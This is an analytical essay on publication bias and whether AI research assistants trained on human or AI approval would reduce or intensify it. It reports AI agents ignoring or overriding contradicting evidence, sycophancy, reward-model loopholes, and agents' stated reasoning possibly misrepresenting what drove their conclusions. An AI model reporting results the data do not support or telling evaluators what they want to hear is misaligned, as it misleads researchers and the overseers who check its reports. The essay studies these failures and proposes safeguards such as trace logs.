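# Which publication biases of human researchers AI research assistants trained on approval would lack or intensify

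## How published research comes to favour positive results, and how AI assistants are trained

Publication bias is a systematic difference between what researchers find and what they publish, usually in favour of positive results. A positive result supports the hypothesis being tested, while a null result gives no clear evidence of the effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if data that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. So if twenty teams test a treatment that does nothing, about one will get a "significant" result by luck, and anyone who reads only that team's paper will think the treatment works.

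AI research assistants now do some of the work that produces this literature, including running analyses, summarising evidence and drafting papers. They have no careers to protect, which removes one well-known cause of the bias, but their developers train them partly on whether evaluators approve of what they write, which might introduce another. Which human habits such an assistant would lack or intensify depends on where the bias enters human research and how training affects the assistant's behaviour.

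### Where the bias enters

The bias towards positive results can start with the choice of question. A researcher who expects journals to refuse null results has a reason to avoid questions likely to produce them. Researchers can also present a pattern they found in the data as something they predicted in advance, which psychologists call HARKing, "hypothesizing after the results are known". *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) distinguishes HARKing, in which researchers fit the hypothesis to the data, from p-hacking, in which they make the data fit the hypothesis.

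P-hacking happens during analysis. Researchers can analyse any dataset using many specifications, each a complete set of choices about sample, variables and statistical model. They p-hack when they try many specifications and report those that reach significance as if they had tried no others. Dorothy Bishop's lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives the example of a team that looks for a link between two mental abilities and has four measures of one of them. If there is no link and the tests are independent, the chance that all four are non-significant is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%. The team therefore has an 18.5% chance of at least one false positive, while a reader would assume 5%. In Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, ten uncorrelated outcome measures raise the rate to roughly 40%, and larger samples do not reduce it.

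Published research can come to favour positive results without anyone cheating, because there is usually more than one defensible way to analyse a dataset, and people find it easy to believe in the one that gave a positive result. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) found signs of p-hacking throughout science but judged its effect weak compared with the real effects under study.

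Researchers then decide what to report. The studies and analyses they never report are called the file drawer. *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes the worst case, in which the journals contain the 5% of studies that are false positives and the file drawers contain the other 95%.

Spin can distort the results that do get reported. It is wording that makes findings look stronger or more favourable than the data support, such as an abstract that dwells on a secondary outcome because the main one failed. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* repeats the definition that medical researchers use, which covers such reporting "from whatever motive". This definition is useful for comparing human researchers with AI assistants, because one can identify spin by checking the text against the data,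 without settling what the writer intended.

Finally, a null result that contradicts an earlier claim can correct the record only if people find it.

De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) showed how these stages add up in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*. They followed 105 antidepressant trials from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where companies must register every trial they intend to use for approval. The FDA considered 53 trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, but 27 of the other 52 were not. Another ten were reported as positive because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one, and 11 more were described in softened wording that obscured the result. Only four articles stated plainly that the drug had not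 beaten a placebo. Positive trials then received about three times as many citations as negative ones.

### The TESS study

Unlike drug companies, academic social scientists mostly have no financial stake in their results, so their work is a better guide to the effects of ordinary research incentives. Their unpublished studies are hard to examine because usually nobody keeps a list of them, but Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) found such a list for *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*.

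Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) is a programme with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers propose survey experiments, such as showing different respondents different wordings of a question. Reviewers assess the proposals, and TESS runs the successful ones on a representative sample of American adults. This gave Franco and colleagues the full population of studies, published or not. Every study had passed peer review before data collection, so the unpublished ones were not simply the bad ones. Nearly all used the same survey firm, and TESS required enough statistical power that a small sample could not easily explain a null result.

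The archive held 249 studies conducted between 2002 and 2012. Franco and colleagues searched for resulting papers, read them, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which the search had found nothing. They excluded seven studies that had become book chapters and 21 whose fate or findings they could not establish, which left 221. They then classified the results as strong (the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses), null (the tests supported few or none) or mixed. They relied on the researchers' own accounts of their findings rather than reanalysing the data, reasoning that researchers decide whether to write a paper based on what they believe they found. The team members classified the results independently and agreed on about 90% of them.

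| Fate of the study | Null | Mixed | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 31 (65%) | 10 (12%) | 4 (4%) |
| Written up, not published | 7 (15%) | 32 (39%) | 31 (34%) |
| Published | 10 (21%) | 40 (49%) | 56 (62%) |
| Total | 48 | 82 | 91 |

Strong results were about 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Most of the publication gap arose because researchers wrote up a smaller share of their null results. They wrote up only 17, and journals published ten of those (59%), compared with 56 of the 87 strong results that were written up (64%). If researchers had written up null results as often as strong ones, and journals had still accepted 59% of them, about 56% of null results would have been published instead of 21%. That estimate rests on only 17 papers, and it is probably somewhat high because researchers may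 well have written up their most interesting null results.

Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed replies from researchers explaining why they had not written up their null results. Fifteen had dropped the project because they thought null results had no publication potential, even where they found the result interesting themselves. One blamed "the discipline's strong preference for p < .05". Nine had given the study lower priority and turned to other work. The remaining two had TESS experiments that failed, and later published papers supporting their original hypotheses with data from smaller convenience samples.

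The pattern has since weakened but persists. *Knowledge Production Processes* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2023) surveyed people who had applied to TESS between 2012 and 2018. Among 107 funded projects, researchers had not written up 28% of non-significant results, compared with 8% of significant ones. They had published 46% of non-significant results and 75% of significant ones. Once they submitted a paper to a journal, the result made almost no difference, with 81% of non-significant submissions and 82% of significant ones ending in publication. This evidence suggests that the fifteen researchers who were pessimistic about journals were wrong, or at least too pessimistic.

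Editors may still contribute to the bias outside TESS, which is only one well-run programme. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to code about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in the abstract. They estimate that a significant result is ten to a hundred times more likely to be published than a null result, though their data cannot show how much of that difference comes from authors and how much from journals. Other fields look better. *Characterizing the File Drawer*, a meta-analysis of educational programmes aimed at parents, found that researchers wrote up non-significant effects on test scores at high rates. TESS does show that a large bias can arise without journals rejecting null results, because researchers hold those results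 back themselves.

### How approval training works

These assistants are large language models, which first learn to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, including the scientific literature. Null findings are underrepresented in that literature, and Chauhan (2026) warns in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems will inherit this shortage. Further training then teaches the models to answer questions and carry out tasks.

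Approval training is the part of an assistant's training that reinforces its outputs according to how human or AI evaluators rate them soon after they are produced. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces the method to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing and robotic agents on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. OpenAI scaled it up to language models with InstructGPT in 2022. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual sequence of training steps.

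Developers begin by fine-tuning the model on examples of good responses. The model then generates several responses to the same prompt, and people compare or rank them. From these comparisons the developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts evaluators' ratings and supplies the training signal in their place. The usual statistical form, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

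$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the scores are equal, evaluators are expected to choose A 50% of the time. If A leads by one point, that rises to about 73%, and if it leads by two, to about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

In the last step the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity it maximises is

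$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}$$

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the assistant's behaviour has moved from that of the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without that penalty, training can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. In commercial practice developers go round this loop repeatedly, with fresh comparisons and updated reward models. Some skip the reward model: direct preference optimization, one of the alternatives covered in the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), adjusts the assistant on the comparisons themselves. Approval still supplies the signal.

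Suppose an assistant must use data to report whether a tutoring scheme raised school attendance. One draft reports no detectable effect. Another reports a significant effect among older girls but omits that the assistant tried thirty subgroups before finding it. If evaluators compare the drafts without checking the record of what the assistant ran, the other twenty-nine subgroups cannot affect their comparison, or the reward based on it.

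The procedure reinforces whatever evaluators favour, though, which need not be positive results. An evaluator who distrusts subgroup findings would choose the null draft, and training would push the assistant towards drafts like it. The familiar danger is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Developers work to reduce it, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

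### Approval is one signal among several

No leading assistant of 2026 learns from human approval alone. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference training as one part of a process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

A checkable reward is a training signal from an automatic test of correctness, such as whether a program passes its tests or a computer can verify a proof. The test takes little effort to run, always gives the same answer the same score, and isn't affected by how appealing the answer sounds. A learned reward model only approximates what people want, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the model being trained can find loopholes in it. However, checkable rewards require a test that someone is able to write. A program can check whether a regression script runs or returns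 a known answer, but nobody has one that judges whether a discussion section gives a null result appropriate weight.

For work of that kind developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written criteria that an AI judge applies one at a time. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), on training models to grade essays, gives the usual formula:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. A rubric for research reports might give three points for answering the question, two for disclosing every analysis tried and one for clear prose. A clear report that answers the question but hides its failed analyses would score 4 out of 6. Without the disclosure criterion, the same report would score 4 out of 4. A rubric can therefore penalise unreported analyses if its author included a criterion for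 them and the judge can detect what is missing. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this dependence on the judge's quality as the drawback of extending such training beyond mathematics and code.

Developers already use this method for research tasks. *PaperGym* (2026) uses rubric rewards to train models to write research plans, which have no answer key. Developers also combine reward signals. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a case in which combining rewards for checkable answers on closed problems with rubric rewards on open questions worked better than using either alone.

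Being "approval-trained" is therefore a matter of degree, and varies by task even within one assistant. Automatic tests may contribute a good deal to its ability to write working analysis code. Its sense of which findings belong in the abstract, and how confidently to state them, must come mostly from human or AI grading and from imitating existing papers. The TESS studies and the antidepressant trials lost most of their null results at these stages of selecting and presenting findings.

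### Motive, opportunity and restraint

AI assistants and human researchers could skew the literature in the same way for different reasons, so a remedy that works on one might have no effect on the other. It helps to split each human bias into a motive, an opportunity and a restraint. The motive is whatever makes a distorted report more rewarding than an accurate one. The opportunity is whatever makes the distortion possible, such as a choice of specifications that readers never see. The restraint is whatever limits the distortion.

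Researchers p-hack to get a publishable result, and the flexibility of data analysis lets them do it. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, people keep trying until they reach significance or run out of money, time or curiosity. Stefan and Schönbrodt build a similar limit into their simulations by assuming that researchers know only a few methods and do not write a script to loop through the options, which is reasonable for people who get tired.

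Changing one part of this process can change the outcome even if the other parts stay the same. From 2005 leading medical journals began to require advance registration of trials, and from 2007 the FDA required it for most drug trials. Companies presumably still preferred positive results, but negative ones became harder to hide. In de Vries and colleagues' data, some negative trials completed before 2004 went unpublished, but all 25 trials completed from 2004 onwards were published, including nine negative ones. The timing is consistent with registration being the cause but doesn't prove it.

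Registered reports instead target the incentive to report positive results. A journal accepts the study on its design, before anyone knows the results, so a positive finding no longer improves the chance of publication. Briggs and colleagues cite an early count from psychology in which 96% of standard articles had significant results, compared with 44% of registered reports. Some of that gap may come from researchers using the format for riskier hypotheses, but the gap is very large.

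When the test is applied to an assistant, a motive means anything in its training or instructions that makes a distorted output more likely than an undistorted one, whether or not the assistant wants anything. A human bias carries over only if something in the assistant plays the same part as the human motive. The bias should be absent if the motive is gone and nothing has replaced it, and stronger if the motive remains but the restraint on it is gone. If the assistant's motive is now to produce whatever the evaluator prefers, the bias can change direction, so a sceptical evaluator might get too many null results.

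A bias can also have more than one motive, and removing one may not remove the bias. Fifteen of the TESS authors left their null results unpublished because they expected journals to reject them, a worry an assistant need not share. Nine did so because they preferred to work on other things. An assistant with no stake in publication could still learn to leave out null results if the people who rated its drafts found such results dull.

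## Without a career: what the assistant loses and what it still learns

In *Science Has a Slop Problem. AI Didn't Start It*, Steve Phelps (2026) makes the optimistic case that AI is well suited to writing papers because "it has no career" and so will not bury a negative result. The scientific community wants faithful reports, Phelps argues, but the people who design and run studies have careers that depend on the results looking good. Phelps would let AI write the papers and move human effort into reviewing them, and has built a prototype journal that works this way, with Anthropic's Claude as the writer.

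The argument needs three premises:

1. Career incentives cause publication bias.
2. An AI assistant has no career.
3. Nothing else pushes the assistant towards the same bias.

If all these premises hold, an assistant will report null results as readily as positive ones. Phelps never states the last premise, but the argument fails without it. Phelps grants that language models have failings, such as invented references and generic hedging, and treats these as engineering problems that careful prompts can fix. Phelps does not consider that a model might have learned to prefer positive results.

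### How much of the bias careers explain

If career pressure causes the bias, researchers under more pressure should report more exaggerated results. Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis (2017) tested this prediction, along with many other suspected causes, in *Meta-assessment of bias in science*. They collected 3,042 meta-analyses from all areas of science. A meta-analysis pools studies of the same question, so those studies can be compared fairly. Within each one, they checked whether studies with a particular feature, such as a small sample or a junior author, reported larger effects than the others. They then averaged these associations across the 1,910 meta-analyses (33,355 individual results) that they could convert to a common scale.

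Most of the patterns found were weak. The table shows how much of the variation in reported effects each one accounts for on its own.

| Pattern | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Small studies report larger effects | about 27% |
| Journal articles report larger effects than theses, conference papers and other "grey" literature | 1.2% |
| Highly cited studies report larger effects | 0.5% |
| Earlier studies report larger effects | 0.4% |
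| Studies with industry authors report larger effects | 0.2% |
| Studies with US authors report larger effects | 0.04% |

The figure for small studies could reflect selective reporting. A small study reaches significance only if its estimated effect is large, so the published ones will tend to have large effects. But the figure could also have an innocent explanation, since researchers who can afford only a few participants may sensibly pick a design that should produce a strong effect.

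None of these rows measures career pressure. Fanelli and colleagues tested it by comparing countries and authors, and their results did not support the prediction that it leads to overestimates. Countries where individual careers depend on publications, such as Germany and the United States, were not significantly more or less likely to produce overestimates, and neither were countries that paid researchers cash bonuses for papers, such as China and Turkey. Countries that fund institutions according to their publications, including Britain and Australia, were significantly less likely to produce them, as were the most productive and most cited last authors.

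Early-career researchers tended to report larger effects, although this was robust only for last authors. This might reflect career pressure, since junior researchers have the most to gain from a striking result. But they also have the least experience, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Career pressure could still bias research despite this evidence. If almost all academics feel pressure to publish, comparing those who feel somewhat more with those who feel somewhat less will miss most of its effect. Publication counts are also a poor measure of pressure, because a scientist with many papers may be secure enough to report a failure. A meta-analysis can only include studies that someone wrote up in some form, so this method would miss most of the null results that the TESS researchers abandoned. Fanelli and colleagues think their conservative methods probably underestimated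 every effect they measured, and they do not rule out a link between pressure and questionable practices.

Some evidence points the other way. Fanelli (2010), in *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?*, found that American papers were more likely to support their hypotheses when the corresponding author worked in a state that produced more academic papers per head. But the study recorded only whether a paper supported its hypothesis, and researchers in productive states might have chosen better hypotheses or run larger studies. The later work deserves more weight because it compares studies of the same question.

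Springer Nature's survey *The state of null results* asked researchers why they hold null results back. Of its 11,069 respondents, 85% thought it important to share null results, but only 30% of those who had obtained one had submitted it to a journal. The chapter *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* covers 1,489 respondents who had null results they thought worth sharing but had never tried to share. Their most common concern, at 69%, was that journals would be unlikely to accept the paper, and 52% did not know which journal to send it to. Only 13% worried about harm to their careers. Among the 1,228 respondents who had published null results, 6% reported such harm.

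These answers fit the TESS replies, where pessimism about journals was also the most common reason. But they probably understate the role of careers. The prospect of rejection matters most to researchers who need their time to produce publications, and 32% of the survey group said there was no incentive to share null results. Career pressure is probably a cause of the bias, but nobody has shown that it is the main one, so removing it may achieve less than Phelps expects.

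### Whose career remains

An assistant has no tenure case, applies for no grants and cannot lose a race to publish first. It also hasn't spent a decade defending a theory. Some of these motives do real damage in human research. One American physicist told the Springer Nature survey that they lost a grant because they had published a paper showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases. Stating a prior belief in the instructions did not change AI analysts' estimates, which gives some experimental support for the assistant's indifference.

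The person using the assistant still has a career, however, and more of it may now depend on the assistant's output. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference. Still, those numbers give researchers a career reason to use an assistant, and they have the same career reason as before to want publishable results from it.

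The user also makes the most important decisions. Researchers in the TESS study never wrote up most of their null results, and an assistant's honesty can't help if nobody asks it to write the paper. Even when users ask, they can request another draft, or keep the positive study and drop the null one. Phelps accepts part of this. His essay calls covert use of AI the worst of both worlds, because the human incentives remain and the researcher gains a tool for making the results look better.

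Faster writing could still get some null results published. In the survey group of 1,489, 20% said that publishing a null result would take too much time, and some of the TESS researchers had moved on to other work. An assistant that can produce a decent draft in an afternoon removes much of that obstacle. This benefit comes from the assistant's speed, so it would be the same if the assistant had a career.

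The developer's commercial interest is a weak substitute for a career as a source of bias. A drug company profits from a particular answer about its drug, but an AI developer usually has no stake in whether a tutoring scheme raises attendance. It profits if the customer keeps paying, so its interest favours positive results only if customers prefer them. In that case, training on customers' ratings could select for positive results without anyone at the company intending it. Research on the developer's own products is an exception, because the developer has a stake in the answer.

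The assistant has no career, as Phelps says, but the literature can stay biased because people with careers still choose what the assistant works on and what happens to its drafts.

### Bias learned from the literature

Even an assistant whose user wants the plain truth could lean towards positive results because of what it has read. Chauhan, whose warning about missing null findings came up earlier, tries to measure how misleading that reading is. The *null result gap* is

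$$\Delta = P(\text{presented as positive} \mid \text{published}) - P(\text{true} \mid \text{published})$$

This gap is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or that replicate. For psychology, Chauhan supposes that papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful. A project that repeated 100 psychology studies found that about 36% replicated, so the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. An assistant that took this literature at face value would accept 92 of every 100 published hypotheses when only about 36 would replicate. Chauhan's estimates for other fields are about 0.60 in drug discovery and 0.35 in cancer biology.

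The psychology figure is probably too high, because a failed replication does not prove a hypothesis false. The replication may have been too small or may have differed from the original in an important way. The gap also doesn't quite measure publication bias, because both of its terms count only published hypotheses. A field could discard every null result and still have a gap of zero if its published positive results were all true. The gap is still sensible to estimate for predicting what an assistant will wrongly believe.

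Chauhan then asks how much an AI system would enlarge the gap as it retrieves papers, generates text from them and evaluates the result. Each stage gets a multiplier, and the product is the *amplification index*:

$$A_\Delta = 1.4 \times 1.3 \times 1.2 \approx 2.18$$

It would be easy to read this as a finding that AI doubles the bias, but Chauhan chose these multipliers and did not measure them. Each one takes its inspiration from research on something slightly different:

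- The 1.4 for retrieval draws partly on the 40-point publication gap in TESS. That gap describes how studies get into the literature, whereas retrieval picks among studies that are already there.
- The 1.3 for generation draws on evidence that AI summaries overgeneralise scientific claims, but a summary can overgeneralise a null result too.
- The 1.2 for evaluation draws on AI judges' preferences for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first, which have no necessary connection to positive findings.

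The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index could never register a stage that corrected the bias, such as an evaluator that marked down reports for omitting null results.

Chauhan's notation is also a problem because $A_\Delta$ stands for two different quantities. One is the product of the multipliers, 2.18. The other is that product times the gap, which for psychology is 0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22. With more cautious multipliers (1.2, 1.15 and 1.1), the first is 1.52 and the second is 0.85. Someone who saw only the 0.85 might conclude that the AI system shrinks the bias, when on the same assumptions the bias grows by about half. The 1.22 also can't be the size of the enlarged gap, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Chauhan describes it as a sign of saturation, but a simpler reading is that multiplication is the wrong model for a quantity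 with a ceiling.

Chauhan calls the figures first-order estimates and describes experiments that would replace them. For example, researchers could build a collection of papers with a known share of null results and test how a system retrieves and describes matched positive and null findings. Until someone runs such experiments, the index supports only the claim that several small biases in the same direction add up to a larger one.

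Chauhan's worked example is more convincing than the arithmetic. Psychologists once had a large and coherent body of evidence for "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it for a while. In 2016 a replication across many laboratories found little support for it. Suppose someone asks an AI system for ways to improve self-control, and its search returns the early papers but not the replication. Without a motive at any step, the system could propose a treatment based on ego depletion, with genuine references and no invented facts, and an automated reviewer could approve it.

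A search tool can retrieve only what somebody recorded, and the missing failures contain useful information. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which chemists trained a machine learning model on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The model then did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. A language model trained on journals has no access to such records.

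### The hypotheses that models leave out

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether language models have picked up the literature's habits, in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They extracted the puzzle, some factual background and the authors' hypotheses from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. After removing cases where the puzzle revealed the authors' answer, they gave the puzzle and background to 26 language models and asked for hypotheses. They then invited the authors to rate five of the AI hypotheses for their own paper, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

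A classifier counted how often each source proposed a null hypothesis, meaning an explicit claim of no effect, no relationship or no difference. According to the results section, people proposed null hypotheses infrequently, and all 26 models, from eight companies, did so significantly less often. Systems that could search the web also rarely proposed one. The abstract makes the stronger claim that no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses, but the results section is more careful and more reliable.

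Bao and colleagues attribute it to the training data. Scientists seldom publish null findings, so the training text contains few of them, and a form of reasoning that is rare in that text becomes rarer still in the output. If this is right, the file drawer affects which questions an assistant suggests as well as what people read, and some studies that would have found null results will never be run.

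The comparison with people is not entirely fair, though, because the human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors may have known their results when they wrote the introduction. Someone who has just found no effect can easily present "no effect" as the hypothesis. The models had only the puzzle, and a puzzle is often worded as if there is an effect. One example in the paper is why group loans have higher repayment rates than individual loans, which leaves little room for the hypothesis that they don't.

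It is also unclear which part of training is responsible. All 26 models had been further trained to follow instructions after learning to predict text. Bisht and colleagues argue that training on human preferences narrows a model's ideas towards what its raters already believe. Testing the same model before and after preference training would show how much each stage contributes. The models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1, and none were Anthropic's, so the exact rates may not hold for the assistants of late 2026.

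The scientists who rated the ideas were more willing to adopt those that resembled their own. On nine-point scales, an extra point for being probably true raised their willingness about two and a half times as much as an extra point for novelty. These preferences are learnable. A reward model that Bao and colleagues trained on the ratings correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two biology ideas a scientist would find more novel. Training an assistant on such ratings would push it towards safe and familiar proposals. That might help null hypotheses in fields where "no effect" is the safe prediction, but not where everyone believes in the effect.

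Bao and colleagues also looked for this pattern in about 39 million published papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but then rose sharply, and more so in medicine, where AI use is higher. They attribute the rise to language models. The timing fits, but comparing fields before and after a date is weak evidence about cause, and many other things changed in publishing over the same years. The classifier is also a concern because it was trained on sentences written by a language model, and its reported accuracy of 99.5% is for sentences of that kind. Even if AI is responsible, the data can't show whether the models or their users dropped the null findings.

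### Evidence that agents ignore

Choosing a positive hypothesis does little harm if the researcher gives it up when the data disagree. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI agents do this. The study ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific areas, on tasks such as identifying the metals dissolved in a solution or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The agents could order more tests after seeing earlier results. The study used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B), each with two kinds of scaffold, the software that prompts a model, runs its tools and returns the results to it.

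To study the reasoning as well as the answers, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label each step in a sample of runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment, an update or a commitment. They then mapped which steps drew on which others. The sample contained 619 runs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* Although the labeller was itself an AI model, it agreed with human experts about 96% of the time in a check on 25 runs, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other.

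In 68% of the runs, the agent did not use at least one result it had obtained. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tried to test. It revised a belief because of contradicting evidence in only 26% of runs, and in 71% it never updated a belief at all. When Ríos-García and colleagues started the agent off with the opening steps of a successful earlier run, its performance on harder tasks, such as identifying molecules, did not improve. It did better on these tasks only when they supplied nearly the whole solution.

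The agents seem to have ignored evidence more from inattention than from attachment to a favourite theory. They ignored it in 82% of runs on routine tasks such as setting up a simulation, where there was hardly a theory to defend, and in 60% of runs on tasks that required testing hypotheses. These rates have no human baseline for comparison, and a chemist whose every step was recorded might also be found to ignore some evidence.

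An agent that ignores evidence will be biased towards positive results if its starting hypotheses are nearly always positive, as Bao and colleagues' results suggest they are. If it starts from the hypothesis that a scheme raises attendance and pays too little attention to the data, it will tend to conclude that the scheme does. Without positive starting hypotheses, ignoring evidence would not create this bias, since the agent could just as easily overlook a result that supports its hypothesis. In a person, this behaviour would be a kind of publication bias, but the agent has no career to motivate it.

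*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested more directly whether agents' answers depend on the evidence. It gave agents three versions of each data analysis task, with the evidence for the correct answer intact, withdrawn, or reversed. Harmless changes, such as shuffling the order of the cells and genes in a dataset, left the answers the same 98% of the time, no different from running the task again. When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents noticed but often gave the original answer anyway, and they still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. Reversing the evidence often didn't change the answer either.

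The Claude agents attempted only 18 tasks from one benchmark and four from another, with three runs of each. If a finding is well established, an assistant may also have good reason to doubt a strange dataset and keep the original answer. But a report on a dataset should state what that dataset shows. If an assistant running a replication fills in the published answer when the data don't support it, the replication will confirm whatever the journals already contain, including their false positives.

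Phelps's unstated premise therefore looks false. Models can acquire a preference for positive hypotheses without a career, most likely from the literature, and agents built on them are often slow to correct it in response to evidence. The direct evidence is strongest for the choice of hypotheses and the handling of evidence. It is weaker for whether an assistant that has plainly found a null result will say so, which is the step Phelps cares about most.

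### Phelps's safeguards

Phelps proposes using the model only with safeguards. A researcher first registers the hypotheses, analysis plan and criteria for drawing conclusions, before collecting data. The AI then writes the paper against that plan, section by section, under instructions to report contradictions clearly and flag every departure from it. Software checks each reference against publication databases and marks the ones it cannot verify. Reviewers sign their reviews, which appear alongside the article, and readers can inspect a log of the whole process, including the prompts. Phelps points out that nobody can inspect a human author's motives in this way.

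Registration is the strongest part of the scheme. A reader who has the plan can see when a paper omits the main outcome, whether the omission came from career pressure or a habit learned from the literature. The antidepressant trials give some reason to think registration helps, since a larger share of the negative trials were published after it became compulsory. But authors can still report a negative trial in wording that obscures the result. Criteria fixed in advance should also help keep the assistant from ignoring evidence, because a rule such as "report no detectable effect if the interval includes zero" leaves it less room to disregard the result.

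The prompts are less informative than Phelps suggests. They show what someone told the model to do, but a tendency it picked up in training won't appear in them. An agent's account of its own reasoning may not reveal the tendency either. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that when current models write out their reasoning, it can be a plausible explanation for an output that was already settled. A better safeguard is the trace log, the record of everything an agent ran and saw, including what it left out of its report. If the software around the agent keeps this log, a dropped analysis will still be in it, even if the agent gives a misleading reason for dropping it.

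It is less clear whether a procedure can make an agent take evidence seriously. Ríos-García and colleagues doubt it because the choice of scaffold explained very little of the variation in their agents' success, but both of their scaffolds were general-purpose. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tested a protocol that makes an agent record each hypothesis, how strongly it believes it, the tests it runs and how the results change that belief. Without the protocol, agents moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence but never explicitly revised a belief. Agents using the protocol did revise their beliefs, which flipped in both directions on every task. The agents assigned these beliefs themselves, so the recorded changes might not always reflect what determined their conclusions, but a reviewer can at least check the records.

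Phelps says the scheme covers only the step between having results and reporting them, and cannot repair a badly designed study or invented data. It also cannot recover a null result that a researcher never submits, or add past failures to the literature that models learn from. To make past failures available, Chauhan proposes databases of null results that AI systems can search, and wants developers to disclose how much negative evidence their systems draw on. Bisht and colleagues recommend a central registry of all AI-generated hypotheses, which would expose the ones that an assistant tested and then dropped. A registry can't list null hypotheses that models fail to propose, so researchers would have to ask the models for those explicitly.

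## Without retraction costs or a lasting reputation

A researcher's career can also suffer if someone discovers that one of their published papers is wrong. This risk discourages researchers from publishing false claims, but it also discourages them from admitting errors they have already published. An assistant with no reputation of its own might therefore be less careful than a person to avoid false claims, but more willing to correct them.

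### What a retraction costs

In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) measured how much a retraction damages a scientist's standing. They took 376 researchers at American medical schools with at least one retracted article from 1980 to 2009, and tracked citations to papers these researchers had published before the retraction. The earlier papers had not changed, so a fall in citations should reflect a change in what other scientists thought of the author. Citations might also fall because scientists had lost interest in the whole topic, so the team excluded earlier papers from the same subfield as the retracted one. They compared these researchers with 759 others whose articles had appeared next to the retracted ones in the same journal issues.

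Citations to the earlier papers fell by 10.7% relative to the comparison group, and the gap appeared to grow over time. The fall was 17.6% when the retraction involved misconduct and 8.2% when it involved an honest mistake, such as a contaminated sample.

Azoulay and colleagues explain the penalty as an inference about the author. Suppose colleagues think a scientist is 80% likely to be reliable, and unreliable scientists have retractions four times as often as reliable ones. After one retraction, the probability that this scientist is reliable becomes

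$$\frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4} = 0.5$$

One bad paper lowers trust in all the others because the same person wrote them.

This shows that a penalty exists, but not that it deters anyone. Journals retract only about one article in ten thousand, so most researchers who publish false claims never face it. If exposure keeps researchers honest, failed replications and colleagues' private opinions probably contribute more than formal retractions.

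### Why researchers keep quiet about their errors

Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, asked 316 scientists whether they had lost confidence in any of their own published findings, and 44% had. The most common reason, at 52%, was a questionable research practice such as p-hacking. The loss of confidence was public in only 17% of cases, mostly in places with no direct link to the original article, such as conference talks or social media posts. The team recruited through social media and mailing lists, some devoted to research methods, so these rates may not hold for scientists in general.

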